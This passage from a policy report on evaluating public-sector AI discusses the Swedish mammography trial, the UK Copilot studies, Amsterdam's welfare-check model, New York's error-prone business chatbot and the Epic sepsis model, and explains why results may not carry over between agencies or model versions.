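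Confidential reporting with public summaries avoids much of the problem, as NASA has shown, but it is harder to arrange for government AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, whereas only two or three probation services may use a particular tool, so removing an agency's name may not conceal its identity. The receiving body could wait until several agencies had reported a similar fault before publishing a summary, unless the fault was dangerous enough to justify an immediate warning. In countries with freedom of information laws, it would also need either to obtain a legal exemption for the original reports or to keep no names, as NASA does.

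The summaries should name the product and version, because a buyer cannot act on a warning about "a transcription tool". Suppliers would fairly object that the reports are unverified, so the body could label them unverified and print the supplier's reply. It should not rank products by number of reports, for the reasons tools A and B illustrate.

Confidentiality should protect people who report mistakes without letting agencies hide measured results. Otherwise an agency could file a disappointing trial as an incident and refuse to release the results, as the Home Office did with its asylum tools. Serious harm also needs different treatment, as it does in aviation. If the note-writing tool puts a threat in the wrong man's record, the service still has to correct the record and tell him, even if it has reported the error in confidence.

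## What evaluations of AI in public services have measured

An incident report can record a tool's failure, but only an evaluation can show whether the tool does better than what the agency would otherwise have used. A clearinghouse needs a supply of these evaluations to rate.

People who have looked for evaluations of AI in public services have found few. The Ada Lovelace Institute's synthesis, *Learn Fast and Build Things*, draws on more than 30 studies from six years of research, according to Government Transformation's *New report calls for strategic rethink in Government AI adoption*. Parker, one of the synthesis's three authors, complains in it that systematic evaluation does not yet exist, as mentioned earlier. She particularly notes a lack of studies that compare a tool's performance and cost with the alternatives, and of studies that re-evaluate a tool as its model changes. The institute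 has a reason to stress this gap because it wants a new centre to fill it, but others agree. Kawakami, Holstein and Zhu (2025), in *A Federal Center of Excellence to Expand State and Local Government Capacity*, found minimal evidence that the new AI services offered to American agencies improve public services. In its guidance on evaluating AI, an annex to the Treasury's evaluation manual, the Magenta Book, the UK government also concedes that few impact evaluations exist. All four case studies in the guidance are hypothetical.

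Existing evaluations differ most in what they compare the AI tool with. A few use a randomly chosen comparison group. Others use a non-random one or the same service before the change, and many rely only on users' estimates of the time they saved.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard or AI-supported screening. The software sorted scans for reading by one radiologist or two and helped the radiologists detect cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

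The breast-screening trial's main outcome was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse than two radiologists, with "much worse" defined as 20% more interval cancers. The plausible range for the ratio is 0.65 to 1.18, so AI may have cut these cancers by as much as 35% or raised them by as much as 18%, which is just inside the 20% limit.

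Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening detects, drew more attention. It was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with two radiologists. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups, so the extra detection did not come with more false alarms. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload.

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports percentages for two groups of about 53,000 women each, which can be converted into numbers of cases. Screening with AI found about 338 cancers and missed 82, while screening without it found about 262 and missed 93. AI therefore found 76 more cancers but missed only 11 fewer. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, who was then treated without benefit. All of them count as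 successes in the sensitivity figure. The gain was in invasive cancers, which are less likely to be harmless than cancers still confined to where they began. This reduces the concern about unnecessary treatment, but nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die.

This trial is about as good as evidence on public sector AI gets. It randomly assigned participants to the AI or to the service's existing practice, and it measured cancers rather than radiologists' opinions of the software. The Swedish government and cancer charities funded it, not a supplier.

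### Copilot in the British civil service

Three British evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, conducted over the same winter, show how much the findings depend on an evaluation's design. Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software.

The largest study gave Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations from October to December 2024. Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) explains that a survey towards the end asked users to choose a band for the time they saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged the 7,115 replies to get 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. Ministers told Parliament that the experiment had used "a robust methodology", according to UK Parliament's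 *AI in Government* (2025).

The survey's estimate that Copilot saved users an average of 26 minutes a day is generous. The survey had no comparison group, so users had to compare a day they remembered with one they imagined. About two-thirds of licence holders did not reply, and they were probably less enthusiastic than those who did. Only 2% of respondents had never used Copilot, although around 20% of licence holders did not use it in a typical month, according to the software's usage records. If the people who did not reply saved nothing, the average falls to about nine minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, but the true figure could be anywhere between nine and 26 minutes, or outside that range if users misjudged their savings.

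The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, evaluated its own 1,000 licences more closely. For *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), staff kept a diary for a week, noting each task they did with Copilot, how long it took, and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The department got 300 usable diaries.

Its analysts then made two corrections that the larger survey had not. They counted time as lost if a user discarded Copilot's output, or did the task only because Copilot was available. The average saving fell from 1.6 hours to 0.8 on summarising research, and from 2 hours to 0.6 on data analysis. Generating an image went from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5. The second correction is harsh, because somebody who asks for an extra summary presumably finds it useful. But time spent on unused output is still lost, and a survey that measures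 only time saved will tend to miss it.

Multiplying these savings by the number of times people did each task gives about 55 minutes a day per diarist before the corrections and about 25 after. The corrected figure is almost the same as the one from the cruder survey. Both rest on users' guesses, so their agreement does not show that either is right. The department therefore also watched people work. Six staff with Copilot and five without did short set tasks, and an analyst who did not know who had used Copilot marked the results out of five.

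| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Data analysis in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are too few for a conclusive result, and some may have been better at Excel than others. Even so, the observed Copilot users were slower at data analysis and made more mistakes, whereas participants had reported large time savings in their diaries. Self-reports may be least reliable when the output looks finished but is wrong, because a user who does not notice the error will count the time as saved.

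The department found no robust evidence that the saved time made staff more productive, though it notes that this was not a main aim and that it collected little data on it. It assigned about 300 of its licences at random, to make the users more typical of the department, but did not track the staff who were not selected. Surveying both groups would have given it a randomised trial.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) has a comparison group, and criticises the two earlier studies for lacking one. Its analysts surveyed 1,716 staff with licences and 2,535 similar staff without them, asking both groups about their time on eight routine tasks. They fixed their analysis plan before collecting any data, which is rare among government evaluations of AI. Copilot users reported spending an average of 19 fewer minutes a day on these tasks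 than non-users. They also rated their satisfaction with their jobs and with the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale.

The estimate of 19 minutes saved is uncertain because it depends on an adjustment for interest in AI. The unadjusted difference between the groups was 10 minutes, and it stayed between 10 and 12 as the analysts adjusted for grade, age, type of job and other differences. It rose to 19 when they adjusted for interest in AI. The department suggests that people who are keen on AI spend longer on these tasks anyway, which would hide part of the saving. That is possible, but the surveys took place months after users had received Copilot, and having it may itself have raised their interest. If so, the adjustment compares Copilot users with non-users who were keener on AI to begin with. A survey before the trial would have avoided this problem,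 but the department did not run one. Licences also went to volunteers and to people nominated by colleagues, so the groups may have differed from the start.

The 19 minutes also cannot be compared with the larger survey's 26, because it appears to be a saving per task. The department's estimates for eight separate tasks range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for finding information, and their average is 19. The eight estimates add up to 155 minutes, a third of the working day, which is very hard to believe.

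### Welfare checks in Amsterdam

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city built a model called Smart Check to replace the caseworker's initial check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and save €2.4 million a year.

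Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The designers left out gender and nationality, but they trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so it could still learn any prejudice in them. For Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists obtained the model, and the city ran their tests on its own data. The results for the original version show why there is no single answer to whether a model is fair.

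| Question about the original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who fares worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share did it flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| What share did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Of those with nothing to investigate, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Of those it flagged, what share had nothing to investigate? | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

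The last row shows the opposite pattern because the city had labelled a larger share of the non-Dutch applications in this data as worth investigating, about 60% against 47%. When two groups differ like this, an imperfect model cannot do equally well for both on every row, and improving one row will usually worsen another. The city chose the second row as its standard, reasoning that the person investigated bears the harm of a needless investigation.

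Amsterdam then measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions in the same way, a step that evaluators of AI often leave out. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction from the model, and more often wrongly flagged Dutch people and women. The city adjusted the weights in the training data until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally, then piloted it on real applications from June to August 2023. (The city's own register lists the pilot as running from April to July.) In the pilot, the model's original bias reversed, and it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations mostly increased, and the share that found a problem barely changed. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

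This was a before-and-after study. The model screened every application during the pilot, so there were no caseworkers' decisions from the same months to compare it with, and nobody could tell whether that summer's applicants were unusual. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the threshold for flagging too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the new bias.

Still, Amsterdam decided in advance what fairness meant, tested for it, stopped when the model failed, and let outsiders see the results. A clearinghouse would benefit from many more entries like it. In 2022, the city's Participation Council, whose members include benefit recipients, argued that using a model to check everybody was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. No evaluation could have answered this objection, because it concerned the system's purpose rather than its accuracy.

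### New York's chatbot

New Yorkers learned from journalists how well their city's business chatbot worked. The city launched the chatbot, MyCity, in October 2023 to help small businesses understand its rules. In March 2024, the news site The Markup found that the chatbot was advising owners to break those rules. For example, Futurism reported that when asked whether an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, the chatbot correctly described the rules for reporting tips but then said the employer could take a cut, which is illegal.

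New York City left its chatbot up even though the mayor admitted that its answers were "wrong in some areas" (Fortune, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, 2024). Officials added disclaimers, corrected some answers and seem to have limited what the bot would discuss, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city took it down in early February 2026, 22 months after the first reports of its errors. By then a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars (TechRadar, *Zohran Mamdani is set to kill off New York's functionally unusable business*).

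Like a count of incident reports, a list of wrong answers does not show how often the chatbot was wrong. Measuring that requires a representative sample of the questions people ask. If city lawyers had marked the answers to 300 real questions from business owners and found 30 wrong, the estimated error rate would have been 10%, with a plausible range of about 7% to 13%. Staff on a city phone line could have answered the same questions for comparison. The city should have withdrawn the chatbot if staff got 2% wrong, but the case for withdrawal would have been much less clear if they got 15% wrong. The exercise would have taken a few lawyers perhaps a week.

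The disclaimers needed testing as well, because a warning that answers may be wrong protects a shopkeeper only if he reads it and checks the answers elsewhere. Horton (2026) reports a similar complaint about Britain in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*. The institute says that the government has no way of measuring whether its methods of overseeing AI are effective.

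### How much of this a clearinghouse could use

The education clearinghouse's rules, described earlier, were written for schools, but they give a rough idea of how these six cases would fare.

| Case | Compared with | What it measured | Would the design pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish breast screening (Gommers and colleagues) | Women assigned by lot to two radiologists | Cancers found and missed | Yes, probably with the top rating |
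| Copilot (Department for Work and Pensions) | Similar staff without licences | Time, as staff reported it | No, because nothing shows the groups were alike at the start |
| Smart Check (Lighthouse Reports) | Caseworkers' earlier decisions | Wrong flags, by group | No, because it is a before-and-after study |
| Copilot (Department for Business and Trade) | Users' own estimates, plus five non-users | Diaries and timed tasks | No |
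| Copilot (Government Digital Service) | Users' own estimates | Time, as users reported it | No |
| New York's chatbot (The Markup) | Nothing | Answers to journalists' questions | No |

One of the six evaluations would pass strict rules for inclusion, and it comes from medicine, where Cochrane and NICE already review trials. A clearinghouse for government AI would therefore add least in medicine, where the evidence is best. Under strict rules, it would open with almost no evaluations of ordinary office work or welfare. Under looser rules, it could publish the other five and mark them as weak. A department choosing an office assistant would still learn something from the diaries, such as how much of Copilot's output users had thrown away.

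### From saved minutes to a better service

Most of the British figures measure time saved on tasks, which does not necessarily mean better services. If the saving of 26 minutes a day held for all 20,000 licence holders, it would amount to about 6% of their working time, or the work of some 1,150 full-time staff. A gain that large should lead to shorter queues, quicker replies, less overtime or less need to fill vacancies. The experiment collected only usage records, survey answers and focus group comments, so it could not show whether any of this happened.

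Time saved by AI may not lead to better public services. Some of it is spent checking the output. One user at the Department for Work and Pensions had to go back over the results to see whether they were relevant, and felt it would have been better to do the job by hand from the start. Other users there said they spent the time on project delivery, strategic planning or support for senior leaders, which may or may not be worth more than the emails it replaced. At the Department for Business and Trade, some used it for training or a lunchtime walk.

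Saving staff time may also fail to shorten waits for the public. Suppose people on probation wait three weeks for a first appointment because the service has too few interview rooms. A tool that lets officers finish their notes six minutes sooner would not shorten that wait. It may still be worth having for the officers' sake, but a minister who had promised shorter waits because of it could not deliver them. In a trial that measured only minutes saved, the tool would look successful both here and in a service short of officers, where it could shorten waits.

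The Ada Lovelace Institute makes a broader version of this point in its briefing on productivity claims. Digital Watch's summary, *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute's findings*, reports that such claims often leave out service quality, staff wellbeing, fairness between groups and the cost of introducing the tool. The Swedish trial avoided this problem by counting missed cancers as well as measuring the radiologists' work. Reading time alone would not have shown whether the software missed more cancers.

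### What a fair comparison needs

Much of the advice in the Magenta Book annex addresses faults in these evaluations. It recommends that evaluators describe exactly what the comparison group does. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, gave all its staff the free version of Copilot a month after its trial ended, so the saving it measured may no longer show what a licence adds. The annex also recommends taking measurements before the tool arrives, using samples that can show how effects differ between groups, and reporting which model was used and how staff used it.

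Earlier measurements show that two groups started out alike, and they also make a trial's estimates more precise. People differ a great deal in how fast they work, and most of that difference existed before the tool was introduced. If officers' earlier times explain half of the variation in their later ones, adjusting for them cuts the standard error by about 30%, so a trial can reach the same precision with half as many people.

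Somebody other than the user should also judge the result wherever possible. The marking at the Department for Business and Trade is an inexpensive way to do this, and with 100 people instead of 11 it would have been more useful than all the diaries. Computer records can also help because, according to the annex, AI tools often sit inside digital systems that already store large amounts of data. A case-management system, for example, may record when an officer opened a note and when she filed it. The evaluator then has to count everything that went into the finished note, including corrections the next day and drafts that the officer abandoned.

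### Are full trials too slow?

Many officials doubt that trials can keep up with AI. The Swedish researchers enrolled their first woman in April 2021 and published the main result in January 2026, and few software suppliers leave a product unchanged for that long. In August 2025 the Government Digital Service argued for a portfolio of pilots so that teams could learn quickly, though it has since moved towards a smaller number of large projects. The 2026 edition of the Magenta Book has an annex on "test and learn" that, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes 'significantly revised' Magenta Book*, treats this as a way to adapt a programme before any full-scale assessment of its impact.

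Testing early versions on a few users is sensible, and the annex on AI recommends it, but it becomes a problem when the full-scale assessment never follows. By the time a tool has stopped changing, all staff may have it, leaving nobody to compare them with. The College of Policing, which sets standards for police in England and Wales, still tells forces that a randomised trial is the most robust way to evaluate an AI tool.

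The five-year figure is also a poor guide to how long other tools take to evaluate. Sweden's trial took that long mainly because cancers that screening misses can take two years to appear, whereas a note-writing tool's effect on the length of a working day appears within weeks.

For tools like that, a staggered rollout can provide a comparison with little extra work. Agencies rarely give everyone a tool at once, because they have to train staff and set up accounts. Suppose a probation service has bought the note-writing tool for all 200 officers but can train only 50 a month. If it draws lots for the order, then in the second month 100 officers have the tool and 100 are waiting, as in a trial that gives it to half of them. With the spread of times assumed earlier, the standard error is again about 1.7 minutes. The draw does not slow the rollout, and the only extra work is holding it and recording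 how long the notes take.

The 12 organisations in the Copilot experiment issued their licences during October 2024. They could have drawn lots to decide which staff got licences in October and which in November, and then compared thousands of people with Copilot to thousands without it for a month. This would have followed the British government's own advice, since the annex suggests randomising the timing of access. An agency can also announce its evaluation plan beforehand. According to HM Treasury's (2026) summary of changes to the Magenta Book, proportionate advance registration is now expected, for example in the Evaluation Registry.

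If everybody already has the tool, the annex suggests randomising encouragement instead. The Department for Work and Pensions could still invite 1,000 randomly chosen staff to a training session on the free Copilot and compare them with 1,000 others. If 60% of the invited group then use it, against 40% of the rest, and the invited group finishes a task one minute sooner on average, that minute must come from the extra 20%, who each saved about five minutes (one divided by 0.2). The standard error also grows fivefold, from about 0.5 to 2.7 minutes if the standard deviation is 12 minutes, so even with 2,000 people the estimated saving would range from roughly zero to ten minutes. Encouragement is therefore a fallback for an agency that can no longer stagger its rollout.

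A staggered rollout can understate the time saved, because officers with the tool may write up joint meetings for colleagues who are still waiting for it. Drawing lots by office instead of by individual prevents most of this but makes the estimate less precise, because people in the same office tend to be alike. With 20 offices of ten officers, and a tenth of the variation occurring between offices, the standard error rises from 1.7 minutes to about 2.3. Managers can also spoil the comparison by speeding up the rollout once early users are pleased, so someone senior has to agree to the timetable at the start.

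The most serious limit is that the comparison ends when the last group gets the tool. In the probation example, it lasts three months, which is long enough to measure time spent and errors but not reoffending. For slower outcomes, an agency can keep a small random share of cases on the old process. Amsterdam could have sent one welfare application in five to its caseworkers throughout the summer of 2023 to learn whether the caseworkers wrongly flagged women at the same rate as the model.

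## Whether a result carries over to another agency or model version

Suppose the probation service randomises its rollout of the note-writing tool and finds that the tool saves each officer ten minutes a day. A neighbouring service wants to know how much time the tool would save its own officers. The more transferable the result, the closer the two savings will be.

Four things can differ between the service that ran the trial and the one reading about it. The population may differ, for example if the second service holds more of its meetings through interpreters, whom the tool transcribes badly. The workflow may differ if officers there have to paste each note by hand into an old records system. The current method matters too, because officers who dictate their notes have less time to gain than officers who type. Finally, the supplier may have changed the AI system since the trial. A clearinghouse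 that rated only the trial's design would miss all four differences, because none of them is a flaw in the trial.

### When fewer cases are real

A result may not carry over to an agency with a different population, even when the tool works equally well in both places. For example, a tool that checks benefit claims for errors might have a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of incorrect claims, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it leaves alone 90% of correct claims.

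City A receives 1,000 claims, and 100 of them contain an error. The tool flags 80 of those, along with 90 of the 900 correct claims, so 80 of its 170 alerts are right, or 47%. In city B only ten claims in 1,000 contain an error. The tool flags eight of them and 99 of the 990 correct claims, so eight of its 107 alerts are right, or 7.5%. In general,

share of alerts that are right = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

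where s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and p the base rate, which is the share of cases that are real.

Investigators in city A open about two files for every error they find, and those in city B open about 13. City A could truthfully report that nearly half the alerts were right, but that would badly mislead city B. For city B to do as well, the tool would have to flag fewer than 1% of correct claims instead of 10%. If city A published the tool's sensitivity and specificity, city B could use its own base rate of errors to work out what share of alerts would be right before buying. Adding these figures to an outcome record would be an easy improvement, but it is not enough, because they also vary from place to place.

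### The sepsis model

The best-documented case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

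Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. When University of Michigan researchers tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays, in a study published in 2021, they got 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model caught a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right. Part of the gap arose because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he thought too imprecise to be useful to doctors.

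*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco et al., 2026) pooled the independent tests of this model and four other Epic tools.

| What the tool predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in independent tests, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Patient getting worse on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
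| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The supplier's figure held up for one tool, nearly held up for another and was far off for the other three. A buyer could not have told from the figures which ones would hold up. The appointment tool is the closest to ordinary public administration, and it did worst, though only two studies have tested it and one of them covered patients with HIV.

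The pooled figures also hide large differences between hospitals. The sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across 11 sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine of these hospitals, in which the model did worse where more patients had cancer, several conditions at once, or sepsis, even though accurate warnings would have been most useful where sepsis was most common.

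Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The second version was clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same places. The results still show all four of the differences listed above.

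As in the benefit example, the share of alerts that were right depended on how common the condition was. Researchers set each hospital's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. With those thresholds, it wrongly flagged 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet 26% of the Oregon alerts were right, compared with 20% in Cleveland, because 6.4% of the Oregon patients had sepsis and only 1.8% of the Cleveland patients did. If the model had wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis in Oregon too, about half of its alerts there would have been right.

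The workflow mattered because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the laboratory has returned a blood count. Hospitals differ in how quickly they return one. The researchers excluded 10% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Georgia for this reason, and 30% at Michigan. A hospital with a slow laboratory would benefit less from the same software.

In the cases that the model caught, it typically crossed the alert threshold 7.1 hours before doctors and nurses at Michigan first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, but only 1.4 hours before those at Emory did. The model's AUROC was higher at Emory (0.90 against 0.82), so a buyer who looked only at that score would have expected the model to give earlier warnings there.

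The AI system also differed from one hospital to the next. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, while the second learns from each hospital's own records. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. A clearinghouse could pass on a method for setting up the model, but each hospital would still have to check the result on its own patients, as Wong and colleagues recommend.

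Their study measured how well the model ranks patients, but not whether fewer of them died. It also began after staff could see the new alerts, which may have prompted them to order the tests that the researchers used to define sepsis. That could have made the model look better than it was.

### An average for everyone and a forecast for one

A clearinghouse that has several trials of one tool will usually publish their average. Suppose ten probation services have each tested the note-writing tool with 100 officers in each group. If officers' daily times vary as much as their meeting times did in the earlier example, each trial has a standard error of 1.7 minutes. The average saving is ten minutes a day, but the true savings vary between services with a standard deviation of eight minutes.

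The standard error of the average is √((8² + 1.7²)/10), or about 2.6 minutes, so the average saving in services like these is probably between 5 and 15 minutes. That looks reassuring. An eleventh service needs a prediction interval, which is a plausible range for one new site:

mean ± t × √(between-site variance + squared standard error of the mean)

When there are few sites, the multiplier t replaces the usual 2, and for ten sites it is about 2.3. The range is 10 ± 2.3 × √(64 + 6.8), so the new service could see anything from a loss of 9 minutes to a saving of 29.

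More trials would not help much. With 100 of them, the average would be very precise, but the new service's range would still run from −6 to 26 minutes, because extra evidence does not reduce the eight-minute spread between services. For the eleventh service, the ten large trials provide about as much information as a pilot of its own with four officers in each group.

The range narrows only when somebody finds out why the services differ. Suppose officers in five of the services used to type their notes and saved 17 minutes on average, while officers in the other five already dictated and saved three. If savings among services of the same kind have a standard deviation of about four minutes, a new service whose officers type can expect to save between 7 and 27 minutes. One whose officers dictate can expect anything from losing 7 minutes to saving 13. The first should probably buy the tool,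 and the second should run a pilot or not use it. Finding this out required no extra trial, only a record of what each service's officers did before, so an outcome record that omits this comparison is much less useful.

### How much results vary in practice

The eight-minute spread is invented, so it isn't evidence of how much results vary in real programmes. The economist Eva Vivalt collected 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme in developing countries, from school meals to microfinance, to see how well one result predicts another (*How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, 2019). Vivalt calculated that a forecast from similar studies would get the direction of a new result right 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The forecast's typical error was more than twice the size of the average effect.

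Other accounts of Vivalt's work give different figures. *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) puts the typical gap between a study and the average of earlier studies at almost 100%. *Generalisability*, a chapter in an online guide to trial design, gives the published paper's figures as 61% for getting the direction right and about 249% for the error. The size of the error seems to depend on the method, but none of these figures gives an official good reason to copy a single result.

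Vivalt could forecast some effects more dependably, getting the direction right at least 90% of the time for the effects of bed nets on malaria, cash payments tied to schooling on enrolment, and text reminders on attendance. This may be because each programme acts fairly directly on the outcome measured. If so, the time a tool saves on writing a note should carry over better than its effect on reoffending.

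Vivalt (2020) reports that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after controlling for study size. The region of the world made little difference in most of her comparisons. So a council might learn more from another council's ordinary rollout in a different country than from a nearby university's showcase project.

Vivalt's picture may be too pessimistic for some programmes. *Understanding the Impact of Microcredit Expansions* (2015) analysed seven randomised trials of small loans to poor households, in very different economies, with a statistical model that separates real differences between sites from chance. Much of the apparent variation was chance, and the effects were reasonably similar. Vivalt had found microfinance to be among the hardest programmes to forecast. Both findings could be right, because if the loans do very little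 on average, small differences are enough to turn a slight gain into a slight loss. The direction is then unpredictable even though every site had nearly the same result. An official could still usefully conclude that the programme is unlikely to do much anywhere.

### Why pilot sites are untypical

The prediction interval assumes that the next site resembles the earlier ones. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), the economist Hunt Allcott tested this assumption using trials run by Opower, an American company that works with electricity suppliers to send households letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. Opower had run 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households by February 2013, and Allcott used the first ten to forecast the results of the other 101.

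Allcott used the first ten trials of an electricity-saving programme, which covered half a million households, to forecast its effect at later sites. Electricity use fell by an average of 1.7% in those ten trials, compared with 1.31% across all 111. Even after adjusting for differences such as house size and electric heating, the forecast for the later sites was too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. In a national programme, that error would have been worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity.

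Suppliers in richer and more environmentally minded areas joined the programme first, and their customers responded more. Suppliers also began with the households that used the most electricity, and so had the most to cut, before extending the programme to the rest. Investor-owned companies tended to wait until others had shown that it worked, and their customers responded less, perhaps because those customers paid less attention to letters from the company. Starting with the most promising sites is sensible, but early results then overstate what later sites will achieve.

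The full set of trials gives a more useful forecast. The estimates ranged from 0.5% to 2.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, and a typical trial had a standard error of 0.18 points. Without the chance variation, the standard deviation between sites is about 0.41 points. By the formula above, a new supplier like the earlier ones could expect a saving of between 0.5% and 2.1%. That range is wide, but all of it is positive, so a supplier could compare the bottom of it with the cost of the letters to decide whether to send them.

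Hospitals that take part in medical trials are also not typical. Allcott found that they are larger, perform more operations and have lower death rates for heart attacks and pneumonia than other hospitals. He describes two trials in the 1990s of an operation to clear the main artery in the neck. The trials admitted only experienced surgeons with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the results came out, and later research found that significantly more patients died at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some of these patients.

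AI pilots have the same bias, and it may be stronger. Teams volunteer for them, as staff did in the Copilot trial at the Department for Work and Pensions, and a manager who volunteers probably has good data and patient colleagues. A clearinghouse should therefore ask how each site came to be in the trial. It could also plot the results in the order in which agencies adopted the tool, to check for the pattern that revealed the bias in Opower's results.

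Allcott found that, for the energy letters, a randomised result from other suppliers was still a better guide than a non-randomised estimate from a supplier's own customers. This supports the case for a clearinghouse. The head of a probation service with a before-and-after figure from her own office might do better to trust ten randomised trials from other offices, but only if their results don't vary much.

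### What the trial counted

A result can also fail to carry over because the trial measured something narrower than the buyer wants. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) re-examines two large trials of text messages inviting patients of UCLA Health, a Californian hospital group, to book a Covid-19 vaccination. In the first trial, a reminder raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 2.8 percentage points within four weeks. Counting vaccinations anywhere in California reduced the gain to 1.0 point. Over eight weeks it was 0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero. The reminder had mostly changed where and when people got a vaccination they would have had anyway.

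UCLA Health might reasonably be pleased with a 2.8-point increase if it wanted to fill its own appointments, but a state health department that adopted the reminder to get more Californians vaccinated would have achieved almost nothing. A trial of the note-writing tool would be misleading in the same way if it left out corrections that officers made in another program.

Saccardo and colleagues also found, across 123 trials, that nudges had the largest effect where roughly 30% of people would have acted without one, and a smaller effect where almost nobody or almost everybody would have. The breadth of the measure and people's initial willingness help explain why academics' nudges did better than governments' by 5.7 points in this sample. DellaVigna and Linos had attributed most of the gap in their own sample to publication bias. If Saccardo and colleagues are right, part of that gap arose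 because results did not carry over from one setting to another, and publishing every result would not have removed that part.

### When the supplier changes the model

Companies now release new general-purpose language models every few months, and a supplier's product can change with them. As the Ada Lovelace Institute complained, public bodies have published little that tracks one tool through such changes. The changes appear to be large. In the British government's tests of GOV.UK Chat, the share of wrong answers fell by more than half as the developers altered the tool.

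The sepsis model has a longer record because independent researchers have tested both versions. Only some findings about the first version became out of date when Epic released the second.

| Finding about version 1 | Did it hold for version 2? |
|---|---|
| AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 at four health systems | No: 0.82 to 0.92 at the same four |
| Between 7% and 14% of alerts right | Partly: 13% to 26%, so most alerts were still false |
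| Accuracy differs a good deal between hospitals | Yes, though the gap was smaller |
| Weaker at hospitals with more complex patients | Yes |

The scores changed between versions, but hospitals still had good reason to expect many false alarms, and more trouble if their patients were very ill, and to test the model locally. A hospital that had read the research on the first version would have been well prepared for the second.

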